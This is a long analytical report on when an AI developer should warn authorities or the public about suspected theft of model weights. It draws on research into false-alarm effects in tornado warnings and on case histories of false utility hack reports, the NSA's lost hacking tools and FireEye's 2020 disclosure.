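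After a false alarm, 58% of respondents expected to be more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions, though 44% expected to be more critical of them. These answers are weak evidence of how people would act, since people who intend to take shelter don't always do it. The estimate for the actual ratio was also too imprecise to rule out an effect.

Other surveys suggest that false alarms do make people less responsive to warnings. Lim and colleagues describe a survey by Trainor and colleagues (2015) of 804 people in counties that had tornado warnings between 2008 and 2010. People took less protective action where the actual false-alarm ratio was higher, although their own estimates of the ratio again didn't match the records. Ripberger and colleagues (2015) found that both false alarms and missed tornadoes reduced people's trust in the weather service and their intention to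 respond.

If residents don't know how often their local warnings are false, it's hard to see how they could be learning to ignore them. A few memorable failures may influence them in a way that a survey question about percentages doesn't capture. Or areas with many false alarms may differ in ways that Simmons and Sutter's regression didn't account for. A developer should count lost trust as a harm of false alarms, but the tornado data don't provide a reliable estimate of its size.

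### Evidence from experiments

In a laboratory, researchers can choose how many false alarms people experience. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, had students run a road-maintenance company through simulated winter nights. LeClerc's doctoral dissertation, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014), gives the details. The analysis covered 354 students, who each played 60 nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000, and leaving them unsalted on a freezing night cost $5,000, so the students should have salted whenever the chance of freezing was at least 20%.

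Most students received advice from a computer, which recommended salt when the chance of freezing reached 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, depending on the group. Between 53% and 68% of its recommendations were false alarms, and the share was highest in the 10% group. Some students also saw the probability of freezing, and a control group saw only the temperature forecast.

The students whose computer recommended salt at a 10% threshold made the worst decisions, which is some evidence of a cry wolf effect. But raising the threshold from 20% to 30%, the remedy implied by Roulston and Smith's model, made no significant difference to trust, compliance or the quality of decisions. Showing students the probability helped more. When the advice used the correct 20% threshold, adding the probability reduced the expected cost of their decisions from $1,050 to $991 a night and made them more likely to follow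 the advice.

LeClerc and Joslyn also report that decisions got worse when false alarms were least common. This finding is less convincing, since the average difference between the 30% and 40% groups was only about $7 a night. Students in the 40% group followed the advice less often, but that may have been sensible, because the computer advised against salting on many nights when they should have salted. Because false alarms outnumbered correct recommendations in every group, the experiment can't show how people treat a system that is usually right.

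In an earlier version of the experiment, the computer used the correct threshold and recommended salt on 42 of 60 nights, 25 of which turned out not to freeze. On average, participants abandoned the advice after only three nights. Explaining how the computer produced the advice, and that following it would benefit them in the long run, didn't help.

Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, found a similar pattern in a more abstract game. In each of 100 rounds, 240 students chose between paying a fixed cost and risking a loss of 100 tokens. Each student saw the probability of the loss, a flat recommendation, both, or neither. Flat recommendations worked better when the best choice was the one students would have made anyway, but probabilities were better at getting them to depart from their usual choice, which is what a warning has to do. The cry wolf effect was stronger for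 flat recommendations, and giving both captured most of the benefits of each.

However, a stated probability can backfire when it is low. LeClerc tested this with 286 students who could buy a special salt to protect against a rare drop to 0°F. The salt was worth buying if the chance of that drop was at least 17%. On the critical night, each student saw the risk in one of three forms.

| Actual chance of 0°F or below | Saw the probability | Saw the odds compared with a typical winter night | Saw only the expected temperature |
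|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (not worth buying) | 15% bought | 41% bought | 28% bought |
| 17% | 17% bought | 65% bought | 38% bought |
| 24% | 18% bought | 91% bought | 74% bought |
| 31% | 29% bought | 91% bought | 83% bought |

Most students who read that the chance was 31% didn't buy the special salt, although it was clearly worth its price. Among those who read that the odds were 13.5 times higher than on a typical winter night, nearly all bought it. The comparison also caused overreaction, since 41% of the students who saw it bought the salt when the chance was only 10%, which was too low to justify buying it.

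This matters for Larkfield because an official who reads "an 8% chance of theft" may file the notice and forget it. For weight theft, a comparison of odds has the further advantage of not depending on the unknown base rate. The monitor's alarm, for example, multiplies the odds of theft by 90 whatever they were before. But that figure sounds alarming, so the notice should also give the resulting probability under a stated base rate and recommend specific precautions.

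People may respond better to low probabilities when the first step is easy. *Lives Saved versus Time Lost* (Ugarov 2023) asked Americans how they would respond to tornado warnings that included a probability. In the online survey, 59% said they would take some protective action at a 10% chance of a tornado within ten miles, but this included looking for more information, which is much easier than sheltering. The study estimates that such warnings would be worth $76 million to $139 million a year more than the existing yes-or-no ones, partly because people whose time is more valuable could wait for a higher probability before taking shelter. Recipients of a theft notice could also act at different probabilities. If the notice gave a probability of 8%, a software vendor might start searching its code for flaws, while a water company might wait for stronger evidence before shutting down equipment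 to install a patch.

### Differences between tornadoes and weight theft

About 1,200 tornadoes occur in the United States each year, and forecasters usually learn soon after a warning whether it was right. They can therefore compare thousands of forecasts with what happened and correct their methods. A developer may never learn whether its weights were stolen, so nobody can check whether the suspicions it rates at 47% are right 47% of the time. At the original threshold, the confidential notice would be worth sending even if the true chance of theft were 2% instead of 47%. The case for the public alert is less secure because its threshold is only 14 points below 47%, and the estimate could easily be too high by that much.

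A developer that sends one notice in five years will hardly lose an agency's trust, but the agency would receive notices from many developers, each with thousands of servers. If developers reported every alarm in the earlier example of 100,000 servers, 92% of their notices would be false. That is a higher share than for tornado warnings, and CISA would probably stop reading the notices closely.

Larkfield can include this in F. Suppose one false notice makes CISA 5% less likely to act on a later, genuine notice worth $200 million. That adds $10 million to the cost of a false alarm and raises the threshold for a confidential notice from 0.5% to about 5%. If there is also a 10% chance that the notice leaks and does as much harm as a false public alert, the threshold rises to about 11%. Monday's 8% would then fall below the threshold, but Wednesday's 47% would still be well above it. A quick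 test before the first call therefore makes sense, but the case for calling by Wednesday holds even if a false notice makes CISA less likely to act on later ones.

A developer can preserve some trust by explaining its mistakes. In *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations*, a University College London briefing, Mackie (2023) advises that people who understand why a false alarm happened will usually respond just as well to the next warning. Trust is harder to repair after repeated false alarms. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* describes the town of Carnation, Washington, where evacuation sirens went off repeatedly without an emergency. Nobody except the mayor came to the evacuation site when they sounded.

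Larkfield could explain a false alarm if the software update turned out to be the cause, but it would have a harder time if the investigation ran out of evidence. Defenders would then have to decide for themselves when to relax their precautions, while the burden of maintaining them kept growing. A family can leave its shelter once the storm has passed, but a stolen model can remain dangerous for years. Patches are less of a problem because a fixed flaw stays fixed and other attackers might have found it anyway. Stricter DNA screening delays legitimate orders every day it continues, so a developer that requests it should include a review date in the notice.

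Unlike a tornado, a thief can also react to a warning. A thief who sees a public alert can hurry to use the model before vendors finish their patches, which makes going public less valuable than the simple formula implies. An attacker could also deliberately set off false alarms until defenders stopped paying attention. Dillon, Burns and John (2018), in *Insights for Critical Alarm-Based Warning Systems*, note that intruders range from highly trained state teams to individuals acting alone, and that including more of these differences makes a risk model harder to build. A base rate drawn from past thefts would be unreliable because the next thief may have different skills and choose a different target.

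Most of the evidence on lost trust comes from householders and students, but a notice about stolen weights would go to professionals. They can ask the developer questions and may understand that a warning issued at 8% probability will usually prove false. But training doesn't necessarily prevent the cry wolf effect. LeClerc cites research in which people responded more slowly to less reliable alarms, with similar results among maritime students using an automated system to spot disturbances. It is easier to judge how agencies and companies behave from cases in which they acted on reports of cyberattacks that proved false.

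## Two false reports of cyberattacks on US utilities

In November 2011, a state intelligence centre in Illinois reported that a hacker in Russia had broken into a small water utility and destroyed a pump. Five years later, The Washington Post reported that Russian hackers had penetrated the US power grid through a utility in Vermont. Both reports were false. Each began with a real internet connection that looked suspicious but had an ordinary explanation.

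### The Illinois water pump

On 8 November 2011, an employee of the Curran-Gardner Public Water District, near Springfield, called in a computer repairman while looking into a failed pump. The repairman searched the logs of the control system, which operators use to run the pumps, and found a June connection from a Russian internet address. The username next to the address belonged to Jim Mimlitz, a contractor whose company had helped set up the system.

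*Comedy of Errors Led to False ‘Water-Pump Hack’ Report* (Zetter, 2011) gives Mimlitz's later explanation. He was on holiday in Russia with his family when someone from the utility called his mobile phone and asked him to look at some data charts. He logged in and looked at them without mentioning where he was.

The utility told the Environmental Protection Agency about the login. Don Craven, one of its trustees, said the utility probably did so just out of caution, and would have had to report a problem eventually anyway. The information reached the Illinois Statewide Terrorism and Intelligence Center, a "fusion centre" where state police and federal agencies share information. On 10 November, the centre issued a report titled "Public Water District Cyber Intrusion". An extract in Control Global's *Illinois Water Hack Causes Confusion* (2011) states that a repair company had "determined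 the system had been remotely hacked into" from Russia. The centre also wrote that the intruder had switched the control system on and off until the pump burned out.

On that day, the centre knew that a pump had failed, that someone had used Mimlitz's account from Russia five months earlier, and that operators had noticed glitches in remote access for two or three months. It had no evidence that these facts were connected. Anyone who searches months of logs after a breakdown will probably find something odd, whatever caused the breakdown.

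A phone call to Mimlitz would have explained the login. The control system's logs would have explained the rest, because according to Mimlitz they showed an electrical or mechanical failure and no sign that anyone had switched the system on and off. He blamed the glitches on an old computer and another contractor's changes to the network.

The report went out on a mailing list for emergency managers and others. It reached Joe Weiss, a security consultant, who blogged about it and gave details to reporters. Yet ICS-CERT, the federal team that investigates attacks on industrial control systems, did not hear of the report until 16 November, six days after its release, according to the team's *Illinois Water Pump Failure Report* (2011). The team found nothing in the log file it received to support the claim of an intrusion, and then sent investigators to the site. On 23 November, it announced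 that it and the FBI had found no evidence of an intrusion, stolen credentials or malicious traffic from Russia.

The correction took thirteen days. SiliconANGLE (2011) reported that Weiss was not convinced by it. Control Global still treated the matter as an open question on 5 December, five days after Mimlitz's explanation appeared.

The pump failure never affected the utility's customers, but the false report led to a real intrusion elsewhere. During the investigation, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) said, accurately, that there was "no credible corroborated data" of a risk to infrastructure (quoted in Krebs on Security, 2011). According to Security Debrief, someone then broke into a water system in South Houston, Texas, in direct response to DHS playing down the Illinois report.

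The leak did help expose the mistake, because Mimlitz learned of the supposed attack from the news, checked his phone records and realised that the activity blamed on a Russian hacker was his own.

### The Vermont laptop

On 29 December 2016, DHS and the FBI published technical details of a Russian hacking operation they called Grizzly Steppe. They included a list of indicators, such as internet addresses the hackers had used, for companies to look for on their networks. The Burlington Electric Department, a city-owned utility in Vermont, loaded the list into its scanning system.

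The table shows what followed. The times of the newspaper's edits come from a Forbes comparison of archived web pages, as quoted by Snopes. Most of the other events come from Connecticut Public's *Botched Washington Post Report Launches Burlington Electric Into National Spotlight* (2017).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Friday 30 December, morning | An employee opens Yahoo to check email, and the laptop connects to a listed address. The utility isolates the laptop and tells federal authorities. |
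| 7:55 pm | The Post reports that Russian hackers have penetrated the grid, citing unnamed officials. |
| About 9:30 pm | The utility announces that it has found malware on one laptop, which was not connected to its grid systems. |
| About 10 pm | Vermont's governor and one of its senators have issued statements condemning the hack. |
| About 10:30 pm | The Post changes its headline to say that a Russian operation hacked a Vermont utility. |
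| Saturday 31 December | The Post adds an editor's note. The utility now mentions only suspicious internet traffic. |
| Monday 2 January, evening | The Post reports that the utility was apparently not a target. |

One call to the utility would have disproved the claim about the grid. Its general manager, Neale Lunderville, said the Post first tried to reach the utility ten minutes after publishing. The Post said it had contacted both of Vermont's large utilities beforehand, but the earliest archived version of its story doesn't mention any attempt to contact them.

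The claim about Russian hackers would have taken slightly more work to check, because someone had to ask what the employee was doing and who else used the listed address. The answers would have explained the alert, but they wouldn't have shown that the laptop was clean. Investigators later found that it contained Neutrino, a package of tools that criminals use to spread malware, but this did not appear to be connected with the Russian operation. When Hackett (2017), in *Hear the ‘Hacked’ Vermont Utility Manager In His Own Words*, asked whether this discovery justified the fuss, Lunderville said that malware on an office laptop would be very different from an attack on the grid.

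Burlington Electric's staff spent much of the holiday weekend dealing with the story, and customers may have wondered whether their data was safe or whether they would lose power. The officials who spoke to the Post remained anonymous.

### Why the matching address was weak evidence

Many unrelated people can use the same internet address. A large mail service handles millions of users through its servers, and a cloud company may rent the same server to a hacker and later to a legitimate business. At least 30% of the addresses on the government's list were commonly used ones, including public proxy servers and machines run by Amazon and Yahoo, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Vermont utility apparently not a target of Russian hacking*, a reprint of the Post's follow-up. Aharon Chernin, whose company passes DHS data on to its customers, told CyberScoop that a handful of the addresses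 would produce "huge numbers of false positives" on almost every network.

Suppose 1,000 utilities check their networks against such a list, and Russian hackers are inside one of them. If a listed address belongs to a popular mail service, perhaps 600 utilities will find a match. If the hacked utility is among them, each match has a 1 in 600 chance of being real. But if only the hackers use the address, and the hacked utility matches along with one clean utility that matches by mistake, each match has a 1 in 2 chance of being real.

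A utility that sees only its own match can't easily tell which kind of address it has found, but federal officials can because they hear from many companies. They soon told Burlington Electric that they had seen the same traffic elsewhere in the country and the address was not always connected to malicious activity.

A senior DHS official defended the list, saying that Russian hackers deliberately blend into legitimate traffic. That is a good reason to search for the addresses, but it also makes a match alone weak evidence of hacking. The government had included a caution that some of the traffic might be legitimate. In October 2017, according to Threatpost, a malware specialist warned that another DHS alert could also set off a wave of unnecessary alarms, partly because its indicators included copies of PsExec, a legitimate tool for administering computers.

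### Weak evidence, overconfident wording and leaks

Weak evidence did little damage on its own. On Friday morning, Burlington Electric reported a weak match to federal authorities, who thanked the utility and said they would get back to it. If the report had gone no further, a few people would have lost some hours of work.

Even before it leaked, the Illinois fusion centre's report misled the emergency managers it was written for, because it presented a guess about a stolen password as an established intrusion. Weiss, who had spread the story, was shocked to learn that nobody had corroborated it, and asked why DHS hadn't at least labelled the information preliminary. If the report had been worded accurately, the leak would have revealed only that a utility had a broken pump and an unexplained login from June, and the story would have been much smaller.

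In Vermont, the exaggeration seems to have begun with the leak. Lunderville said that a federal official had misread the utility's report as describing an intrusion into the grid. But the utility's wording was also at fault. Its first public statement, still on the website of the Burlington Electric Department (2016), says the government's alert was about "a malware code" and that the utility "detected the malware" in a laptop. The utility had actually detected a connection to an address. If its confidential report used the same words, the official's mistake is easier to understand.

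That error lasted longer than the one about the grid. VTDigger (2016), a local news site, used the statement to report that Russian hackers had "penetrated" a utility computer. On 3 January, Snopes debunked the grid story but listed as true the claim that malware on the laptop was reportedly similar or identical to the Russian hackers' own, even though its article quoted the Post's follow-up, which had already reported otherwise. The utility had dropped the word "malware" by Saturday, but too late to stop other outlets from repeating it.

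Limiting circulation would have helped in both cases, but in Illinois the report also didn't reach people who needed it. It went to a long mailing list six days before the federal investigators heard of it, and nobody sent it to Mimlitz. Afterwards, the state police said that federal and other agencies had compiled the report. DHS replied that a report of its own would have needed approval from six offices. A police spokeswoman told Zetter that the centre's internal review was focused on how Weiss had obtained a copy. Stopping that leak would have prevented the publicity, but the official recipients would still have had a false report.

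Careful wording can partly survive a leak. In July 2026, WIRED's *A Leaked Memo Ties Cyberattacks on Minnesota Water Utilities to Iran* reported that officials thought Iranian state-sponsored hackers were "likely" responsible but had not named a specific group. The headline left out both qualifications.

### Whether the utilities were right to report

Burlington Electric mostly did its duty, and the mistakes were mostly other people's. The government had asked companies to report suspicious activity, and only the government could compare the utility's match with matches at other companies. A US official said the utility "did what it was supposed to do". Some in the administration feared that the episode would discourage other companies from reporting, but Lunderville told Hackett that his utility would keep reporting.

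The defence is weaker for Curran-Gardner. The utility had phoned Mimlitz in June to ask for help with the system, so it could have asked him about the login before telling anyone else. Reporting the login was still reasonable, but the report should have included his answer, or at least the fact that nobody had asked him.

These cases became famous because they went badly wrong. Other weak reports may have proved false without anyone outside the agencies hearing about them, so the two cases can't show how often a confidential report causes this much trouble.

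### What a developer should do with one login or one match

If the base rate of theft is 1 in 1,000 and an unexplained login raises the odds tenfold, as assumed earlier, an AI developer with no other evidence would put the chance of theft at about 1%. This is above the original 0.5% threshold for a confidential notice but well below the 11% threshold that allows for lost trust and leaks. A match like Burlington Electric's would leave the chance at about 0.2%, below both thresholds. If an agency has asked companies to report matches, the developer should report it as a match, not a suspected theft.

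Both kinds of evidence are easy to check. If an address matches, the developer can count how many of its other machines contact the same address. If hundreds do so during ordinary work, the match adds almost no evidence. If the evidence is a login, the developer can ask the account's owner whether they logged in.

Larkfield's login is more suspicious than the one in Illinois, because it happened on the same weekend as the monitor's alert and the engineer was on a plane without internet access. But a scheduled program may have used the credential, or the engineer may have lent it to a colleague. Suppose asking the engineer takes an hour and would clear up 30% of false suspicions. At a 47% chance of theft, asking would save an expected $159,000 in false-alarm costs, while each hour of delay would cost defenders about $78,000. Larkfield can take about two hours to try to reach the engineer before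 it calls CISA. Counting lost trust and leaks would justify a longer search, though someone who was on a flight on Saturday should be easy to find by Wednesday. Since the engineer could be the thief, Larkfield should also check the engineer's answer against its records.

If the login remains unexplained, the notice should describe it that way, with a title such as "Unexplained login to machines that store model weights". The title "Theft of model weights" would repeat the fusion centre's mistake. The text could report the login, the six-hour gap in the logs and the monitor's alert, then state separately that theft is one possible explanation and that nobody has found a copy outside the company. It should also list the checks Larkfield has and hasn't made.

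Larkfield should also write a public statement before it calls CISA, in case the notice leaks. Burlington Electric had to write one while the story was spreading, and got an important detail wrong. If a more careful notice and a ready statement halved the expected harm from a leak, the threshold for a confidential notice would fall from about 11% to between 8% and 9%, so Larkfield could justify calling CISA on slightly weaker evidence.

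## Stolen hacking tools at the NSA and FireEye

The US National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and helps defend American networks, lost hacking tools in the 2010s. The companies whose products the tools attacked apparently heard about the loss late or not at all. The utilities in Illinois and Vermont had made the opposite mistake by reporting intrusions that never happened. FireEye, an American security company, lost a different set of tools in 2020 and announced the loss publicly within about two weeks.

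Many hacking tools are exploits, programs that use a flaw in someone else's software to break into it. The most valuable exploits use a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about and so hasn't fixed. The theft of an exploit is much like the theft of model weights. The thief gains an ability, the owner can't recall the copy, and most of the people at risk are third parties who need time to prepare. The theft is also easy to miss. *The Story of Jian* (Itkin and Cohen, 2021) contrasts it with the theft of a nuclear submarine, which would make headlines at once, while a stolen exploit can simply be emailed to another continent.

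### Three years without a warning

In August 2016, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published tools for breaking into firewalls made by companies including Cisco and Fortinet. Firewalls filter the traffic entering and leaving a network. Reuters' *Probe of Leaked U.S. NSA Hacking Tools Examines Operative's 'Mistake'* (2016), citing four people with direct knowledge of the FBI-led investigation, reports that an NSA employee or contractor had left the tools on a remote computer during an operation about three years earlier. The leading theory was that Russian hackers found them there.

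The person admitted the mistake soon afterwards. The NSA then adjusted its sensors to look for anyone else using the tools, but it didn't tell the manufacturers. It did not feel obliged to warn them immediately because the sensors detected no foreign spies or criminals using the tools on American or allied targets. The manufacturers issued fixes only after the tools were public.

The NSA declined to comment on this account. Investigators had not ruled out that the person left the tools exposed on purpose, or that several people made similar mistakes. They presumed that the Shadow Brokers worked for Russia but had not established it. If the account is right, the NSA spent three years in a position like Larkfield's, knowing that a thief could have taken a copy but not whether one had. It would notify only on evidence that others were using the tools, a much stricter standard than evidence of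 theft.

### What the NSA gained by silence

Once a manufacturer fixes a flaw, the exploit stops working on every updated machine. By staying silent, the NSA could keep using the tools itself. It might also have caught a rival using them and learned the rival's targets and methods.

The earlier rule for sending a notice can include this benefit. Let G be the value of the secrets that a warning would destroy, whether or not anyone stole the tools. With F as the cost of a false alarm and D as the loss that a timely warning would avert, warning is better than silence when

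p > (F + G)/(F + D)

With the earlier figures for a confidential notice (F of $1 million and D of $200 million), the threshold is 0.5% if G is zero. It rises to 75% if the secrets are worth $150 million, and if they are worth more than $200 million, even proof of theft doesn't justify a warning. Evidence that someone is using the tools raises D, because the harm is no longer hypothetical, so an agency that values its secrets highly may reasonably wait for such evidence.

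Rick Ledgett, the NSA's deputy director until April 2017, defended keeping some flaws secret in *No, the U.S. Government Should Not Disclose All Vulnerabilities in Its Possession* (Ledgett, 2017). He wrote that hacking tools protect troops and disrupt terrorist plots, that the NSA had historically disclosed over 90% of the flaws it found, and that other countries would not follow if the United States disclosed the rest. These arguments support keeping a flaw secret while nobody else knows about it. The computer scientist Nicholas Weaver thought such a policy was defensible only until the NSA had reason to suspect that an adversary had the exploit. Ledgett's article doesn't really answer that objection, beyond saying that agencies must safeguard the flaws they keep.

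An AI developer has almost no operational reason to withhold a warning, because its model will work just as well for customers afterward. But the agency that receives the developer's notice may have a strong one, since it might prefer watching the thief to alerting the victims. A developer that wants software vendors to know should therefore ask the agency what it will do with the notice.

### What the sensors could miss

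The NSA's rule also depended on the agency being able to detect misuse. Weaver (2016) argued in *The NSA's Hubris and the Shadow Brokers 0-day* that it probably couldn't. An attacker would first compromise a computer inside an organisation, then use the leaked Cisco and Fortinet exploits to attack the firewall from there. If the sensors were the systems that search traffic on major internet links, they would not detect this, because the traffic stays inside the victim's network.

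The NSA might have seen the exploits by hacking the attacker's computers. In that case, warning Cisco could have revealed its access to those computers, a secret even more valuable than the exploits, so the agency would have had a reason to keep quiet even if it saw misuse. Weaver cautioned that the sources may have used "sensors" loosely. Even if the sensors worked perfectly, a warning after the first attack would have come late, because a responsive company can still need a couple of weeks to produce and distribute a fix.

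Later discoveries support Weaver's doubts, although they involve other tools. Symantec's *Buckeye* describes a hacking group that used variants of NSA-linked Windows tools from March 2016, more than a year before the Shadow Brokers released versions of the same tools. The group first used them against a target in Hong Kong, and an hour later against a school or university in Belgium. One of the flaws it exploited remained unfixed until March 2017. Symantec doesn't know how the group got the tools, but suggests the hackers may have rebuilt them from network traffic they captured during an NSA attack.

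Itkin and Cohen, of the security company Check Point, found a clearer case of copying. A Chinese group known as APT31 had the actual files of an NSA-linked exploit, built its own version in 2014 and used it from at least 2015, about two years before Microsoft fixed the flaw in March 2017. Microsoft's fix came after the defence company Lockheed Martin caught the exploit in use, so the target may have been American. Nobody outside the NSA knows whether it was watching for these tools, or saw them and said nothing.

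Larkfield can estimate the cost of warning defenders only when it sees misuse. Suppose the thief starts using the model after 30 days and Larkfield notices at once. If defenders lose 2% of the warning's benefit per day, as assumed earlier, 40% is left. At a 47% chance of theft, the rule has an expected gain of $38 million, compared with $93 million for notifying CISA immediately. If Larkfield notices only one misuse in five, the expected gain falls to $7.5 million. Avoiding false alarms saves only about $14 million, including the allowance for leaks and lost trust.

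### From EternalBlue to WannaCry

The best-known of the lost tools is EternalBlue, an exploit for a flaw in the Windows file-sharing service. The NSA used it for more than five years, according to a Washington Post report that Schneier discusses in *WannaCry and Vulnerabilities* and Goodin summarises in *Fearing Shadow Brokers Leak NSA Reported Critical Flaw To Microsoft*. NSA officials warned Microsoft after learning that the Shadow Brokers had stolen the tool, and Microsoft then prepared a fix.

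| Date | Event | Time from Microsoft's fix |
|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | The Shadow Brokers publish the firewall tools | 7 months before |
| January 2017 | The group lists other tools it holds | About 2 months before |
| 14 March 2017 | Microsoft releases the fix | – |
| 14 April 2017 | The group publishes EternalBlue | 31 days after |
| 12 May 2017 | WannaCry begins to spread | 59 days after |
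| 27 June 2017 | NotPetya begins to spread | 105 days after |

WannaCry was a ransomware worm, a program that copied itself from computer to computer, locked the files and demanded payment. It hit hundreds of thousands of computers in more than 150 countries, according to the White House's *Press Briefing on the Attribution of the WannaCry Malware Attack* (2017), which blamed North Korea. CBS News' *"WannaCry" ransomware attack losses could reach $4 billion* (2017) reported a $4 billion estimate from the risk-modelling firm Cyence, while other groups expected losses in the hundreds of millions. By July, Cyence's estimate had risen to $8 billion, according to Insurance Journal (2017). Tom Bossert, the White House homeland security adviser, admitted that "to some degree, we got lucky". Losses would probably have been larger if a programmer hadn't found a way to switch the worm off.

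NotPetya was more destructive than WannaCry. The Loop's *Surprising stats* cites a US government estimate that NotPetya cost $10 billion, and gives $4 billion for WannaCry. NotPetya also used EternalBlue, but Ledgett attributes most of the damage to stolen passwords and other credentials, so it would be wrong to blame the NSA's silence for the whole $10 billion.

Ledgett also argues that the attackers would have used other flaws if these had not been available. That may be true of NotPetya, which had another way to spread. The argument is less convincing for WannaCry, because it is hard to replace a flaw that lets a program take over machine after machine without anyone clicking on anything. If Microsoft had learned of the flaw years earlier, far fewer machines would have been vulnerable in May 2017, though no one knows how much of the damage that would have prevented.

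Several parts of the story remain unconfirmed. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said that WannaCry's exploits came from the NSA, but Ledgett, who had recently left the agency, would say only that they "allegedly" did. When a reporter asked Bossert whether the flaw was among the roughly 10% of flaws that the government does not disclose, he replied that it predated the administration.

The account of the NSA's warning to Microsoft also relies on unnamed officials. Engadget's *Microsoft says it already patched 'Shadow Brokers' NSA leaks* (2017) points out that Microsoft credited nobody with reporting the flaws, although it thanked a long list of people for reporting others fixed that month. Nextgov's *Microsoft says it's all patched up* (2017) reports that on the day of the April release, Microsoft said only reporters had contacted it about the leaked materials. Microsoft's statement could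 still be true if the NSA had reported the flaws earlier without mentioning the theft.

The date of the NSA's warning matters most, but it is not public. In September 2016, Weaver urged the agency to tell companies about any other exposed exploits, since the NSA could work out from the operative's mistake what else the thieves might have. If EternalBlue was among those exploits, a warning then could have given Microsoft's customers several more months to install the fix. But nobody has shown that the Windows tools, including EternalBlue, were lost in the same way as the firewall tools.

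### Why the fix had not reached many machines

Microsoft's customers had 59 days to install the fix before WannaCry, but many didn't. Microsoft's *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online* (2017) calls this a failure to keep up with basic maintenance, but accepts that updates can be "a formidable practical challenge". Ledgett explains that companies often customise their systems, so an update can break something the business depends on. He adds that some don't budget for updates, and that people with pirated copies may not be able to update at all.

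Others ran versions of Windows that Microsoft no longer supported. Microsoft issued an emergency fix for Windows XP only after the attack had begun.

Britain's National Health Service had more warning than most. NHS Digital, which ran its computer services, sent an alert on 17 March, three days after Microsoft's fix, according to the law firm Penningtons' analysis, *The National Audit Office investigation into the Wannacry ransomware attack*. It sent another in April. The attack still disrupted at least 34% of the NHS trusts that run hospitals and other services in England, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NHS trusts were warned about WannaCry cyber attack, NAO report finds*. Every infected organisation had an unpatched or unsupported version of Windows.

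The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) found that the Department of Health had no formal way to check whether trusts had acted on the alerts. In 2014, the government had also told trusts to plan to move off old software such as Windows XP by April 2015. Some still hadn't moved two years after that deadline, so lack of time can't have been the only problem.

Microsoft's customers may also have lacked a sense of urgency. Microsoft rated its March fix critical, but customers could not know that a hostile group held a working exploit. Goodin reports that the NSA officials who warned Microsoft failed to convey the severity of the flaw to the outside world. When the exploit appeared in April, Fortune (2017) called the release a "dud" because a fix already existed. The day after the release, however, CISA's *Microsoft Addresses Shadow Brokers Exploits* (2017) warned that the tools could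 pose a critical threat and that unsupported software was especially at risk.

Poor compliance makes a warning less valuable but doesn't justify withholding it. If only 60% of defenders acted on Larkfield's notice and D fell from $200 million to $120 million, the original threshold for a confidential notice would rise only from 0.5% to 0.8%. A better response to the NHS's experience is to ask recipients for a specific action by a specific date and have someone check whether they took it.

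### FireEye's notice

In late November 2020, FireEye's security team looked into a minor alert that an employee's account had registered a second phone to receive login codes. This often happens when a popular new phone comes out, but the team asked the employee, who had not registered one. In *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye, Inc*, Mandia (2021) told Congress that more than 100 staff then worked on the investigation almost around the clock. They concluded that a foreign intelligence service had broken in and taken the company's "red team" tools, which staff used to imitate attackers and test customers' defences.

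FireEye announced the theft on 8 December. It said it believed an adversary had the tools, but it didn't know whether the thief meant to use or publish them (FireEye, 2020). It had seen no sign of either, so under the NSA's reported rule it would have kept quiet.

FireEye's notice included defensive measures, so recipients could act without first judging how worried to be. The company's securities filing, reproduced by Board Cybersecurity (2020), reports more than 300 countermeasures, mostly rules that common security programs could use to recognise the stolen tools. FireEye also published a list of flaws to fix and gave the countermeasures to the Department of Homeland Security. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Alert* passed on the warning and advised updating vulnerable software and requiring a second proof of identity for remote logins.

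In the filing, FireEye also separates its claim about the tools from its claim about customer information, as Larkfield should in its notice. FireEye states as fact that the tools were stolen, but says only that it has so far found no evidence that customer information was taken from its main systems. It promises to contact customers directly if that changes.

FireEye gave notice of the stolen tools on 8 December, before it knew how the intruders had got in. Its staff found the answer a few days later, when they took apart widely used network-monitoring software from a company called SolarWinds and discovered malicious code hidden in its updates. FireEye told SolarWinds on 12 December and published ways to detect the code the next day. Waiting for this discovery would have delayed the notice about the tools by only five days, but the investigators couldn't have known in advance how long they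 would need.

FireEye also made good use of the two weeks before its announcement. A notice in late November would have reached defenders earlier but with fewer countermeasures, or none. The earlier formula for waiting treats delay as only a loss to defenders, so a developer should reduce the assumed loss if it spends the time preparing something defenders can use. The NSA could not have justified its delay this way, because it spent the time watching for misuse and prepared nothing for the manufacturers.

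By February 2021, FireEye had published more than 500 countermeasures, and Mandia still knew of no attacker using the tools. The countermeasures may have made the tools useless, or the thief may never have wanted to use them. In either case, the benefit of the countermeasures was probably modest, because the tools contained no zero-days, many were already public, and FireEye did not think they would greatly improve the thief's abilities.

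FireEye's shares fell by as much as 9.8% after it disclosed the hack, according to Sebenius (2020), in *Cybersecurity firm FireEye discloses that it was hacked, sending its shares spiraling*. F does not include this cost of a true warning. Mandia told Congress that companies don't share information quickly because they fear lawsuits, falling share prices and bad publicity. He proposed confidential reporting with legal protections, modelled on the system through which American pilots and air traffic controllers report safety problems without punishment.

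FireEye still had an easier decision than the NSA. Its business is helping customers defend themselves, so openness could win back some of the trust it lost. Because its tools relied on known flaws, it could describe the tools publicly without giving attackers anything new. If the NSA had published an unfixed flaw in Cisco's firewalls, it would have helped every attacker who read about it. Instead of staying silent, the NSA could have warned Cisco privately, then warned the public once a fix existed.

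### Why stolen weights are harder to defend against

EternalBlue exploited a flaw in one company's product, so that company could protect every customer who installed its update. No equivalent fix exists for a capable general model, because even if vendors repair every flaw it has found, the thief can use it to look for more. The model may also help with fraud or weapons design, where there is no software to patch. A developer's notice therefore has to reach many kinds of defenders and can give each only partial protection.

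FireEye's countermeasures wouldn't work well for stolen weights either. Its tools were fixed programs, so a scanner can search for pieces of their code. A stolen model can write different code each time, and an attack it planned may look like any other. Waiting for signs of misuse would therefore work even worse for weights than for the NSA's firewall exploits, because investigators who caught an attack in progress might not be able to tell which model was used.

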